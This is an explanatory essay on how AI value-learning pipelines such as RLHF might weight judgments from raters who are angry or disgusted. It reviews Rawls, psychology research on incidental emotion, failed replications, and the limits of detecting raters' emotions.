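# Weighting emotionally charged judgments when an AI system learns human values

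## Why emotion is a problem for systems that learn values

Value learning is the practice of inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The people who supply these judgments (raters) may be paid annotators, ordinary users or people giving testimony, and some judge while angry, disgusted, frightened or elated. Designers have to decide how much an emotionally charged judgment should count. Preference data rarely include any record of how the rater felt, so designers mostly ignore the emotion, which in effect gives charged judgments the same weight as calm ones.

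Suppose an annotator starts her shift still angry from a bitter argument with her partner. Her first item concerns a restaurant owner who withheld two months' wages from a cook. She has to rate how harsh a penalty the owner deserves, from 0 to 10, and choose between two draft answers from an AI system. Both drafts recommend back pay, but one adds a warning and the other adds a heavy fine and prosecution. She enters an 8 and picks the harsher draft. On a calm morning she might have entered a 6, or she might still have entered an 8, because withheld wages make plenty of calm people angry.

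### From one judgment to a trained system

Her choice between the drafts is a preference label, a record that a rater preferred one of two outputs. The main method for training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters compare or rank outputs. Second, designers combine the rankings wherever several raters saw the same output, for example by majority. Third, they use the combined rankings to train a reward model, which scores any output. Fourth, they train the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels.

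Labels come from ordinary users as well as paid staff. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes companies prompting users to choose between two responses, and nobody monitors the state users are in when they choose. The same paper reports an agreement rate of 76% for the annotators OpenAI selected through screening for GPT-3 and 63% for Anthropic's. Because annotators often disagree anyway, a label changed by anger doesn't stand out.

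The obvious hope is that such errors average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine the assumption behind that hope, which is that every label is a noisy sample of one stable probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′. They let the preference depend on the rater's state s instead:

p_s(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(y | s) − r(y′ | s) )

Here r(y | s) is the score that a rater in state s would give to answer y, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training uses only the average over whatever states the raters happened to be in. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability by δ, that average is

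p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without the shift.

Suppose a fifth of the people who rate the wage case are angry about something else, such as an argument at home, and their anger raises the chance of picking the harsher draft by 15 percentage points. If calm raters would split 50–50, the whole group would split 53–47 in favour of the harsher draft. Collecting more labels does not fix this. The raters' arguments at home are independent of one another, but the resulting errors cancel only when they point in different directions, which they don't if anger mostly pushes people towards harshness.

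A three-point shift in the labels can have a large effect on the trained model. A reward model that fits the labels exactly will raise the harsher draft's score by about 0.12 relative to the milder one. The last training step then multiplies the odds of the harsher draft by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their own figures are also illustrative. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit but no measured effect, and their concern is sustained strain among annotators rather than one bad morning, though the algebra is the same for both. The effect would be hard to check at present because available datasets contain prompts, responses and labels, often timestamps and sometimes rater identities,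 but almost never the rater's state.

A system can also learn from testimony, in which people state or vote on general principles for what it should do, such as "employers who hold back wages should face prosecution". The nearest existing method is Collective Constitutional AI. As Coyne describes it, a representative outside body picks the principles and a language model judges outputs by them. People can give reasons with a statement but not with a click, so statements can provide more evidence about what made them angry. But a principle stated in anger also has a wider effect, because it applies to every case that falls under it.

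### Rawls's rule

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) gives a well-known rule from moral philosophy for this situation. Rawls wanted principles that match our "considered judgments", meaning those we make under conditions favourable to the sense of justice. He wrote that we can leave aside judgments we make with hesitation, when "upset or frightened", or when we stand to gain one way or the other, because they are likely to be mistaken or to reflect too much attention to our own interests. He also argued that these criteria identify the conditions in which people think well about any subject, so using them does not favour one moral view over another in advance.

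Rawls's earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), is less strict about emotion than readers of the book might expect. It lists seven conditions for a considered judgment, and none mentions being upset. The judge must not face punishment for deciding one way or stand to gain personally, because fear and partiality obstruct justice. A competent judge still has emotional leanings but tries to know them and allow for them. Rawls even held that it doesn't matter whether emotional attitudes caused a considered judgment. Most annotation tasks fail the conditions that the dispute be real and that both sides be heard, but the angry annotator does rather well on the rest: nobody will punish her, she gains nothing, and she probably feels certain. Her rating of 8 is most likely to fail the stability condition, which requires competent judges to decide similar cases the same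 way at other times.

The later rule would exclude her 8, which seems too hasty. She could be upset because she is angry at her partner or because she is angry at the restaurant owner, and only the first gives an obvious reason to distrust her verdict. If the unpaid cook testified, the rule would count even more heavily against him, because he is upset and also has a stake in the outcome.

Rawls also meant the rule for people examining their own convictions. He said that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author counted. Someone who sets aside her own angry judgment can reconsider it the next day and restore it. When a company sets aside a rater's judgment, however, the rater may never learn of it.

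The judgments a system starts from could matter a good deal. Rawls allowed that they may affect where reflection ends, but he declined to speculate further. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. It faces the same difficulty because the extrapolation has to begin from actual minds. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk changes his mind. The designers must still decide whether to include his wish for revenge in the starting material.

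### Anger at the case and anger from elsewhere

Rawls's rule ignores the distinction psychologists make between integral and incidental emotion. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) use "integral emotion" for emotion that arises from the judgment at hand. Incidental emotion comes from something else but carries over into the judgment, usually without the person noticing. For example, anger from one situation prompts people to blame individuals in another who had nothing to do with the first. In the wage case, the annotator's anger at the owner is integral, and her anger at her partner is incidental.

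Integral emotion can mislead too. Lerner and colleagues give the example of people who are afraid to fly and drive instead, though driving the same distance is more likely to kill them. So the term "integral" describes only where an emotion came from, and philosophers dispute whether such emotions are a good guide.

The two kinds of emotion are also hard to separate in experience. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that both are often present at once and together make up what a person feels about something, and that people can mistake incidental feeling for a real reaction to it. The annotator's anger at her partner and her anger at the owner feel to her like one anger when she enters her 8.

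Emotions also need to be distinguished from moods and traits. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a mood as mild, fairly long-lasting and without a specific object, while an emotion is more intense and is about something. By noon the annotator's anger may have faded into a bad mood, which is still incidental to everything she rates but harder for her to trace. A trait is a lasting feature of the person, such as a short temper or strict views about employers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate a rater's state from her traits. This distinction matters because removing the effect of a state might recover what the rater thinks, but removing the effect of a trait discards part of it.

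Fatigue is a separate problem, since a tired rater may feel nothing in particular about anyone. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which proposes a system for deciding who should label which item, treats fatigue and mood as separate variables. It assumes, rather than finds, that each extra point on a ten-point mood scale makes an annotator 6% more accurate. That assumption suits tasks with a known right answer, but there is none for a question such as what the penalty for withholding wages should be. It would also rank an elated rater above a calm one, which is odd for moral questions.

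### What the judgment is for

Suppose a system could determine that the argument at home accounted for one of the annotator's eight points. Whether the designers may subtract that point depends on why they asked her. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters and finds all three in published work, though researchers often don't state which one they are using. He does not discuss emotion, so the claims below about anger are inferences from his models.

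On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took this approach in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for hiring annotators. Designers in this position may overrule any rating they disagree with, whether or not the rater was angry. A rater's anger matters only as a sign that her rating may differ from the one they would have given.

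On the evidence model, her rating of 8 gives the designers a reason to believe something they might otherwise have got wrong. Because it is evidence, they would be irrational to ignore it, but they may discount it if it is unreliable, as a court discounts a witness who had the sun in her eyes. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. Even anger at the owner needs some vetting if the designers want to know what the owner really deserves. But if they want to know what the public thinks of wage theft, public anger at wage theft is part of the answer, and only the quarrel over breakfast distorts it.

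The authority model instead treats raters much like a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to follow. Designers have reason to act on these judgments because of who the raters are, not because the judgments are correct, so they cannot discount a rater for being unreliable. Election officials, similarly, do not count a ballot at half value because the voter was angry. To discount an angry rater, designers need a different justification, perhaps a rule that the raters or the people they represent accepted beforehand and that binds everyone alike. Coyne does limit the raters' authority by requiring a verdict about harm to be a reasonable view of harm. But that test applies to the verdict, and a rating of 8 for withholding two months' wages passes it whatever the rater's mood.

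Coyne ties the choice of model to the kind of standard behind each question, and recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions rather than using one pipeline for everything. In the wage case, whether the owner owed the money is a matter of fact, and whether most people would find his conduct outrageous is a matter of community opinion. Reasonable people arguably go on disagreeing about how heavy the penalty should be, with no independent standard to settle it, so Coyne would allow the extension or authority model there but not the evidence model. Someone who thinks there is a fact about deserved punishment would choose the evidence model, and Coyne concedes that the choice is in effect a metaethical one. The same angry woman could therefore give two answers in the same minute, one that designers may discount for unreliability and another that they may not.

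Existing instructions seldom make the role clear. The InstructGPT annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that an annotator could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, community standards or her own conscience. If nobody has decided what the judgments are for, designers cannot say what would justify discounting one, and they can easily fall back on their own moral views.

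### Four things to do with a charged judgment

Say that four other raters, all calm, each gave the restaurant owner a 6. The system can treat the angry 8 in four ways:

- Keep it at full weight. The average penalty is then 6.4.
- Down-weight it, so that it counts for less than one judgment while the number stays an 8. At half weight the average is 6.22. At zero weight, which is Rawls's rule, it is 6.
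- Correct it, by estimating how far the rater's state shifted the judgment and removing that shift. If the argument added one point, the 8 becomes a 7 at full weight and the average is 6.2.
- Re-ask, by putting the same case to the same rater later or under changed conditions.

Giving her answer half weight and correcting it by one point produce almost the same average here, but they require different assumptions. Down-weighting requires only a judgment of how far to trust her. Correction replaces her answer with a different number, so it requires an estimate of the size and direction of the shift. It also requires a reference state, presumably calm, in which her answer would count as her own.

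A rule for removing judgments from training data can determine what a system learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their filter targeted inconsistency, not emotion, so the figure does not apply to removing emotional judgments.

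The rater's role narrows the options first, because under the authority model only keeping her judgment or asking her again leaves her standing intact. For the other roles, designers need to know whether she was in a marked emotional state and how much the case contributed to it. They also need a rough estimate of how far such a state shifts this kind of judgment, since a shift of a tenth of a point is not worth acting on. If the case itself made her angry, they have to decide whether her anger is a distortion or a sign that she understood what happened to the cook. Asking her again costs money and assumes that she can still be found. It also assumes that her calm answer on Thursday is a better guide to her values than her answer on Monday.

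## How far emotional states shift moral judgments

Lowering the angry annotator's rating from 8 to 7 is worth doing only if unrelated anger adds about a point. If the argument at home added only 0.2 points, subtracting a whole point puts her rating 0.8 points below her calm answer, four times as far from it as before. A correction of c points for a true shift of s points leaves an error of |s − c|, so it helps only when c is less than twice s.

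Psychologists estimate s by experiment. They put some people into an emotional state by means unrelated to the case, leave others in a neutral state, and compare how harshly the two groups judge the same misdeeds. They usually report the result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If ratings of the restaurant owner had a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of 0.5 would mean that the group averages differed by one point. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

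### Disgust

Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* why most of this research concerns disgust. People mostly get angry at something they already see as an offence, so an angry person's harsh judgment could come from the anger or from the belief that somebody did wrong. Excrement and rotting meat disgust people even when nobody has done anything wrong, so disgust is a cleaner test of how a feeling by itself can affect moral judgment.

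To test whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, experimenters have had people judge misdeeds at a filthy desk, in a room smelling of "fart spray", after watching the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*, and under a hypnotic suggestion to feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". The disgusted participants judged more harshly in several well-known experiments but not in others, even though checks nearly always confirmed that they felt disgusted.

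Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments, 31 published and 19 unpublished, on whether inducing disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The experiments came from a database with 5,102 participants. The combined effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen neutral one about 53% of the time. Inducing disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in judgments.

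Even that estimate may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, though the difference fell just short of conventional significance. The smaller published experiments also tended to report the largest effects, as you would expect if small experiments that found nothing went unpublished. Landy and Goodwin adjusted for this with a method called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical experiments to make the spread of results symmetrical. It added ten to the published set, and the estimate fell to −0.01 (interval −0.12 to 0.10). That figure depends on a guess about missing experiments, but the real unpublished experiments also averaged close to zero.

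The manipulations may also provoke reactions other than disgust. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict digging through the toilet. Either reaction could make later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect, so Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust. The distinction matters less for a filter than for a theory of disgust, because annoyance with whoever set the task is also incidental to the wage case, and annotators presumably feel it fairly often.

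Effects varied between experiments by more than chance would explain, so some conditions could have much larger effects than the average of 0.11. Foul tastes and smells had larger effects than disgusting pictures or films, while imagining or remembering something disgusting had almost none. The type of offence made no detectable difference, although some researchers had expected disgust to matter mainly for sexual or bodily offences.

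Landy and Goodwin also looked at 13 experiments in which people judged acts that were not wrong. Disgust made these judgments harsher by d = 0.21 (interval 0.05 to 0.37), and the effect was again larger in published experiments than in unpublished ones. If this effect is real, it would matter for annotation, because many of the outputs that annotators compare contain no wrongdoing, but 13 experiments with the same confounds are limited evidence.

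Later work has mostly failed to support the hypothesis that disgust makes moral judgments more severe. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, Johnson and colleagues (2016) tested 1,412 people across two samples. They found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of moral judgments, and no evidence of one among people who are especially aware of their bodily states. But Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, calls the wider debate about disgust and morality unresolved, partly because of how researchers manipulate disgust and moral judgment.

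### The bitter-drink experiment

The idea that tastes have an especially strong effect on moral judgment drew much of its support from one experiment, which Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz published in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water and asked them to rate the wrongness of six acts from 0 to 100. The acts included shoplifting, a politician taking bribes and a man eating his dead dog. People who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than those who had water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). If a quarrel at home shifted judgments as much as the bitter drink did, the annotator's 8 would need a correction of about two points.

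Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies at eight universities, with 1,137 participants. They used the original six stories, and reviewers checked each laboratory's procedure, including a video of a mock session. The bitter drink did disgust participants, who rated it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness, against 1.36 for water. But their moral judgments hardly differed, with average wrongness ratings of 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after punch.

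On a 100-point scale, the bitter drinkers' judgments were 1.7 points harsher than the water drinkers' and 0.6 points milder than the punch drinkers'. In the pooled analysis both differences were compatible with zero, and further tests indicated that neither was likely to exceed d = 0.30 in either direction. In a separate regression, the gap between bitter and water was statistically significant. But disgust can't explain that gap, because the pleasant, sweet punch produced a similar one. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might have this effect. They also found no sign that conservatives were especially susceptible, which the 2011 article had claimed, though only 162 of their participants were conservative.

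The data behind the 2011 article have also come under scrutiny. *From the GRIM archive* (2025), a post on a research-methods blog, applies an arithmetical check called GRIM, which tests whether a reported average is possible for a group of a given size when people answer in whole numbers. Seven of the 12 averages in one of the article's tables were impossible. The blogger eventually obtained the dataset through a colleague and found that the cause was harmless, as the article had swapped the sizes of the punch and water groups. With the sizes corrected, the blogger could reproduce every result except two contrasts.

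Participants also rated how appalling each act was, which the article never mentions. The effect of the drink on these ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.091, against 0.002 for the immorality ratings in the article). The blogger suspects that the researchers left the second measure out for that reason, but it is hard to be sure, and reviewers or editors may have asked for a simpler story.

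The blogger also complains that the bitter group's answers to the six stories are strangely inconsistent, especially among conservatives, where a standard index of consistency is negative. I put less weight on this because the bitter group included only six conservatives. Ghelfi and colleagues, using the same stories, also got negative values in two subgroups of just over 20 people each.

*Psychological Science* lists the article in Volume 22, Issue 3 (2011) without a retraction label, but the failed replication and the unreported measure make its effect size an unreliable basis for a correction.

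### Anger, sadness and happiness

The annotator is angry rather than disgusted, and there is less evidence on anger. *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports six experiments with 727 people in total. The dilemmas set the greater good against a moral norm, and a statistical model separated three influences on the answers: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Incidental happiness made people less sensitive to norms. Incidental sadness and anger had no significant effect on any of the three.

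That weakens the case for a filter aimed at angry raters, since it was the happy participants whose judgments shifted. Still, a small effect of anger could easily have gone undetected. Even if all 727 people had been split into two equal groups for a single comparison, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.21 or more. Dilemmas may also be a poor test of anger's effects, because anger might make someone want a heavier penalty for a wage thief without changing her view on whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

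Research on blame is closer to the wage case. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people either a video meant to anger them or a neutral one, then examined how they assigned responsibility in what seemed to be a separate study. They also made some participants accountable and left others anonymous. An annotator who clicks on a draft without giving reasons is more like the anonymous participants.

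In *Rage and reason* (Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), participants watched a video of an adult beating a teenager. Some learned that the attacker was punished, some learned that he went unpunished, and the rest did not know his fate. All three groups were equally angry, but their anger carried over to unrelated cases of harm only when the attacker had gone unpunished. Participants in that group also used simpler and more punitive reasoning about who was responsible.

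This result matters for any system that corrects raters' judgments according to how angry they seem. Two equally angry raters' judgments can shift by different amounts if one of them feels that the matter is settled. If private quarrels work the same way, the effect of a quarrel on a rater's judgments would depend on whether her partner had apologised before she started work.

Landy and Goodwin also describe an experiment in which Seidel and Prinz (2013) angered people with an irritating sound. They then judged harm and unfairness more harshly, but not offences against purity. Withholding a cook's wages is unfair, so it is the kind of offence that anger affected. However, Seidel and Prinz also reported that disgust affected only purity offences, and Landy and Goodwin's pooled data did not support that pattern. The finding about anger could be equally unreliable.

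### Mistaking where a feeling came from

The usual explanation for carry-over is misattribution. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in the 1980s, in their "affect-as-information" account, that people judge how bad something is partly by how they feel, and don't always know where the feeling came from. The annotator reads about the cook, notices that she is seething, and takes her anger as a sign of how badly the owner behaved. If this account is right, her anger should lose its influence once she recognises its source.

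Some findings fit the idea that disgust affects moral judgments when people mistake its source. Landy and Goodwin mention a pilot study in which participants put their arms into a gooey, disgusting substance and judged no more harshly afterwards. The experimenters suggested that the cause of the disgust had been too obvious to mistake. In an experiment by Cameron, Payne and Doris (2013), disgust affected the judgments only of people who were poor at telling their own emotions apart.

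Ghelfi and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants what the study was about. Among those who had no idea, people given the bitter drink had an average rating of 72.4 and people given water 67.9, a much larger gap than in the full sample. Among participants who had guessed at least part of the hypothesis, the bitter-drink group judged slightly less harshly than the water group, but the difference was not significant.

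But the unsuspecting punch drinkers averaged 72.2, almost exactly the same as the unsuspecting bitter drinkers, so something other than disgust mistaken for disapproval raised the ratings. Participants also guessed the hypothesis only after rating their drinks, and some may have worked it out at that point. Calling the gooey substance "too obvious" is the sort of explanation researchers give after an experiment fails. Few sources of disgust are more obvious than a vile drink one has just swallowed, yet Landy and Goodwin point out that the 2011 experiment reported one of the largest effects of all.

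The misattribution account is plausible, but it does not predict how large the shift is. If it is correct, the shift would also be harder to measure, because asking a rater about her mood before she judges might remind her of its real cause, such as an argument at home, and so reduce the shift.

### Emotional people and emotional states

Personality studies report much larger numbers than experiments that induce disgust, and designers could easily use them by mistake. In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza asked 202 Americans how they would feel about things such as mould on leftovers, and had them judge misbehaviour at a high school. People who said they would be more disgusted judged moral violations more harshly (r = 0.30). That correlation corresponds to about 9% of the variation in judgments, compared with the 0.3% that Landy and Goodwin found for experimentally induced disgust.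 It converts to roughly d = 0.63, so a designer who mistook it for the effect of being disgusted would overcorrect almost sixfold.

The correlation doesn't show whether passing emotional states shift moral judgments. A squeamish annotator might give the restaurant owner an 8 every day, whatever her mood, while one who isn't squeamish always gives him a 6. Squeamishness would then predict their ratings perfectly, even though neither annotator's rating changes with how they feel.

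Disgust-proneness correlates with stricter moral judgments but doesn't necessarily cause them. Landy and Goodwin point out that the cause could run the other way, because someone with strict standards will notice more unwashed bodies and dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often. Political outlook could also produce both, since conservatives tend to report more disgust and, at least under some conditions, to be more punitive.

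Landy and Piazza's results suggest that disgust has no special link to moral judgment. People prone to irritation, or to negative feelings in general, also judged moral violations more harshly, though the correlations were weaker. Disgust-prone people were also harsher about merely imprudent acts, such as running in the rain or eating junk food. In further studies, disgust-prone people rated other people as less competent and gave more extreme ratings of beauty and ugliness. Landy and Piazza conclude that people with strong feelings make more extreme evaluations of all kinds.

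Researchers have to assign people to emotional states at random, or compare the same person in different states, to find a state's effect. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2025), in *How the incidental emotions of anger and guilt influence our judgments*, randomly assigned 204 men to an angry, guilty or neutral state before the men read a forensic report, and also measured their personalities. Guilt felt at the time was associated with more severe judgments and with explaining events by the person rather than the situation, while a lasting tendency to feel guilty was associated with wanting to reverse one's decision. The researchers found no interaction between state and trait emotions.

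### What size of shift a filter should expect

None of these experiments measured the effect in people who label data for AI systems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan an audit to do so. The effect could differ in annotation, because participants in the experiments judged a handful of misdeeds once, mostly on rating scales, whereas annotators may compare hundreds of outputs over a shift.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) compares human annotators with language models, but the emotion it studies is the narrator's, added to the description of each case. For example, a narrator buys a purebred puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Four annotators rated 100 situations for moral acceptability from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one.

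Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts they found in language models. Four annotators are too few to establish that, and they varied a lot. Negative emotions lowered one annotator's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. More importantly, the emotions were the narrator's, so the results don't show how raters' own anger affects their judgments. A narrator's remorse is part of the case and may be a good reason to judge more leniently.

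Language models' moral judgments can also shift with the emotion in a text, which matters if designers consider replacing upset raters with a model. In Qwen-3-8B, the most sensitive of the seven models tested, a positive emotion in the text raised acceptability by 1.21 points and a negative one lowered it by 1.15. GPT-5.1 shifted by only 0.12 and 0.24 in the same directions. Using a model to score angry testimony could therefore introduce a new distortion, depending on the model chosen.

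Research on disgust is still the best available guide for human raters. The table below applies its effect sizes to the wage case. It assumes that penalty ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that calm raters split evenly between the two drafts, that a fifth of all raters are angry about something else, and that anger shifts judgments as much as disgust does. The conversion to choices also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.

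| Effect size (d) | Where it comes from | Shift on the 0–10 scale | Angry raters choosing the harsher draft | All raters choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Landy and Goodwin, all experiments | 0.2 | 54% | 50.9% |
| 0.19 | Top of their confidence interval | 0.4 | 58% | 51.5% |
| 0.30 | Limit in the tests by Ghelfi and colleagues | 0.6 | 62% | 52.4% |
| 1.09 | The 2011 bitter-drink experiment | 2.2 | 86% | 57.2% |

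The 15-point shift in choices assumed earlier for the wage case would require a d of about 0.39, larger than any of the pooled results support. With d = 0.11, the whole group would split about 51–49 instead of 53–47, and the effect on a trained model would shrink accordingly. Subtracting a full point from the annotator's rating of 8 would make it more accurate only if her anger had added more than half a point, which means a d above 0.25. Subtracting 0.2 points would be easier to defend, but it would lower the five raters' average only from 6.4 to 6.36.

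Real anger could have stronger effects than these experiments suggest. Experimenters can show people an upsetting film, but they can hardly recreate a bitter argument with a partner. Anger may also affect judgment differently from disgust. A company that suspects a larger shift among its own raters would have to measure it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.11 by comparing angry raters with calm ones, it would need about 1,300 people in each group. Comparing the same raters on different days would take fewer people, if the company recorded how they felt.

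## Detecting a rater's emotional state

Before a company can measure how anger shifts its raters' judgments, it has to know who was angry and when. It could ask the raters, read what they write, watch their faces, record their voices or heartbeats, or look for clues in the timing and order of their work. These methods all detect anger indirectly, through signs that often accompany it but also have other causes.

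### Asking the rater

The cheapest method is to ask the annotator to rate her own anger from 0 to 10 before she sees the wage case, after she has judged it, or both. She knows about the argument at home, which a camera can't detect. But researchers can't measure the accuracy of her answer, because they have no better measure of her feelings to compare it with.

The timing of the question changes what it measures. Asked before the case, it measures only the anger the rater brought with her. If the question also weakens that anger's effect, as the misattribution account suggests, her judgment might improve but would no longer be comparable with those of raters who weren't asked. Asked after the case, the question measures her anger at her partner and her anger at the owner together. She may also report strong anger to match the 8 she has just entered.

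Asking a rater how she feels before each of 500 judgments would take about 83 minutes of her shift if each question took ten seconds. A company would more likely ask only at the start and end of the shift, and would miss anger that came and went in between, such as after an argument at lunch. Raters also have a reason to hide their anger once they learn that angry judgments count for less, particularly if they suspect that the lower weight affects their pay.

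Self-report will be least accurate for people who are bad at telling their own emotions apart. If anger affects judgment as disgust did in the experiment by Cameron, Payne and Doris, it also shifts these people's judgments the most.

### Reading what the rater writes

When a rater explains her choice or gives testimony, other people or a language model can read the resulting text for signs of emotion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such readings with the writers' own accounts. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own posts from the previous year. For each post, they ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral".

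Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of readers.

The researchers scored the readers on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the emotions readers named that the author had also ticked. Recall is the share of the author's ticked emotions that readers named. F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. The scores below are macro averages, meaning the researchers scored each emotion separately and then averaged the results, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

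| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1, all 28 labels | F1, seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who matched the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column shows the scores after the researchers merged the labels into joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral. The scores rose but still weren't good, so the readers must also have often confused emotions less similar than joy and excitement.

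The models did better than people only because they found more of the authors' emotions, not because they were more precise. Authors called 6.3% of their posts neutral, but the models' majority vote was neutral for only 0.1%. This is a problem for a filter, which has to recognise calm judgments as well as angry ones.

Anger was among the easier emotions to read, along with love and sadness. But even for the best-recognised emotions, agreement with the author did not exceed 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

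All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well detect emotions better. But some of the shortfall comes from the posts themselves. One author introduced a pet dove in a single cheerful line and ticked love, excitement and optimism, which few readers could have worked out from the wording. Other posts were replies in Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see. Many authors also ticked "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Even a better model can't detect a feeling that the text doesn't show, although it might make more use of context if given it. Telling the 2024 models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference.

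The labels that authors gave their own posts are also an imperfect standard. The authors labelled posts that were between a day and a year old, and they reported what each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it. Two of the researchers checked the labels against the posts, a third settled disagreements, and they judged 9.2% of the labels clearly at odds with the text. The researchers kept these labels in the analysis because nobody else can verify what an author felt.

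Applying these figures to annotation adds further problems. An annotator who only clicks on a draft leaves no text to analyse. If she explains her choice, she will be writing about a cook who went unpaid for two months. Words such as "disgraceful" may describe that case accurately whatever her mood, so a language model could easily misread them as signs of her emotional state.

### Why agreement among observers isn't accuracy

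Developers usually train and test emotion detectors on labels from third parties, who look at a text or a face and say what emotion they see. If several observers agree, their answer becomes the "gold standard". A detector that scores 90% against such labels is good at predicting what observers would say, but the score doesn't measure how often the observers are right about the person's emotion. Observers can agree and still be wrong, because they may all be relying on the same misleading cue.

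In Li and colleagues' data, the five models gave a unanimous verdict on 84% of posts for a typical emotion, and the human readers did so on 70%. Much of this agreement is easy, since most posts clearly don't express grief or remorse. Still, the models agreed with one another far more than their F1 of 0.40 against the writers' own labels would suggest. Adding a sixth model with the same biases would make the verdict look firmer without making it more accurate.

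Onlookers' labels are fine for some purposes. Li and colleagues accept them for hate speech, where the label should partly capture how other people perceive a message. But a filter for angry raters has to detect how the rater felt, so a company buying a detector should ask who supplied the labels used to measure its advertised accuracy.

### Faces, voices and heartbeats

The same problem affects cameras. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But how people express anger varies a great deal between cultures, situations and people in the same situation. A scowl can also accompany other emotions, or none. For example, an annotator who scowls while reading two long drafts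 is probably just concentrating.

Alan Cowen and colleagues argued in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate over facial expressions had concentrated too much on six emotions and their stock expressions. On their account, people can distinguish dozens of emotions from faces, bodies and voices, so the unreliability of the six stock expressions doesn't show that faces are uninformative. This is a fair objection to dismissing facial evidence altogether. But much of their evidence concerns what observers perceive, and a system that filters judgments by emotion would still need evidence about what the rater felt.

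Voice analysis has the same problem, and most annotators work in silence. It would be more useful for spoken testimony. The cook might raise his voice when he describes what happened because he is upset, or because the phone line is bad.

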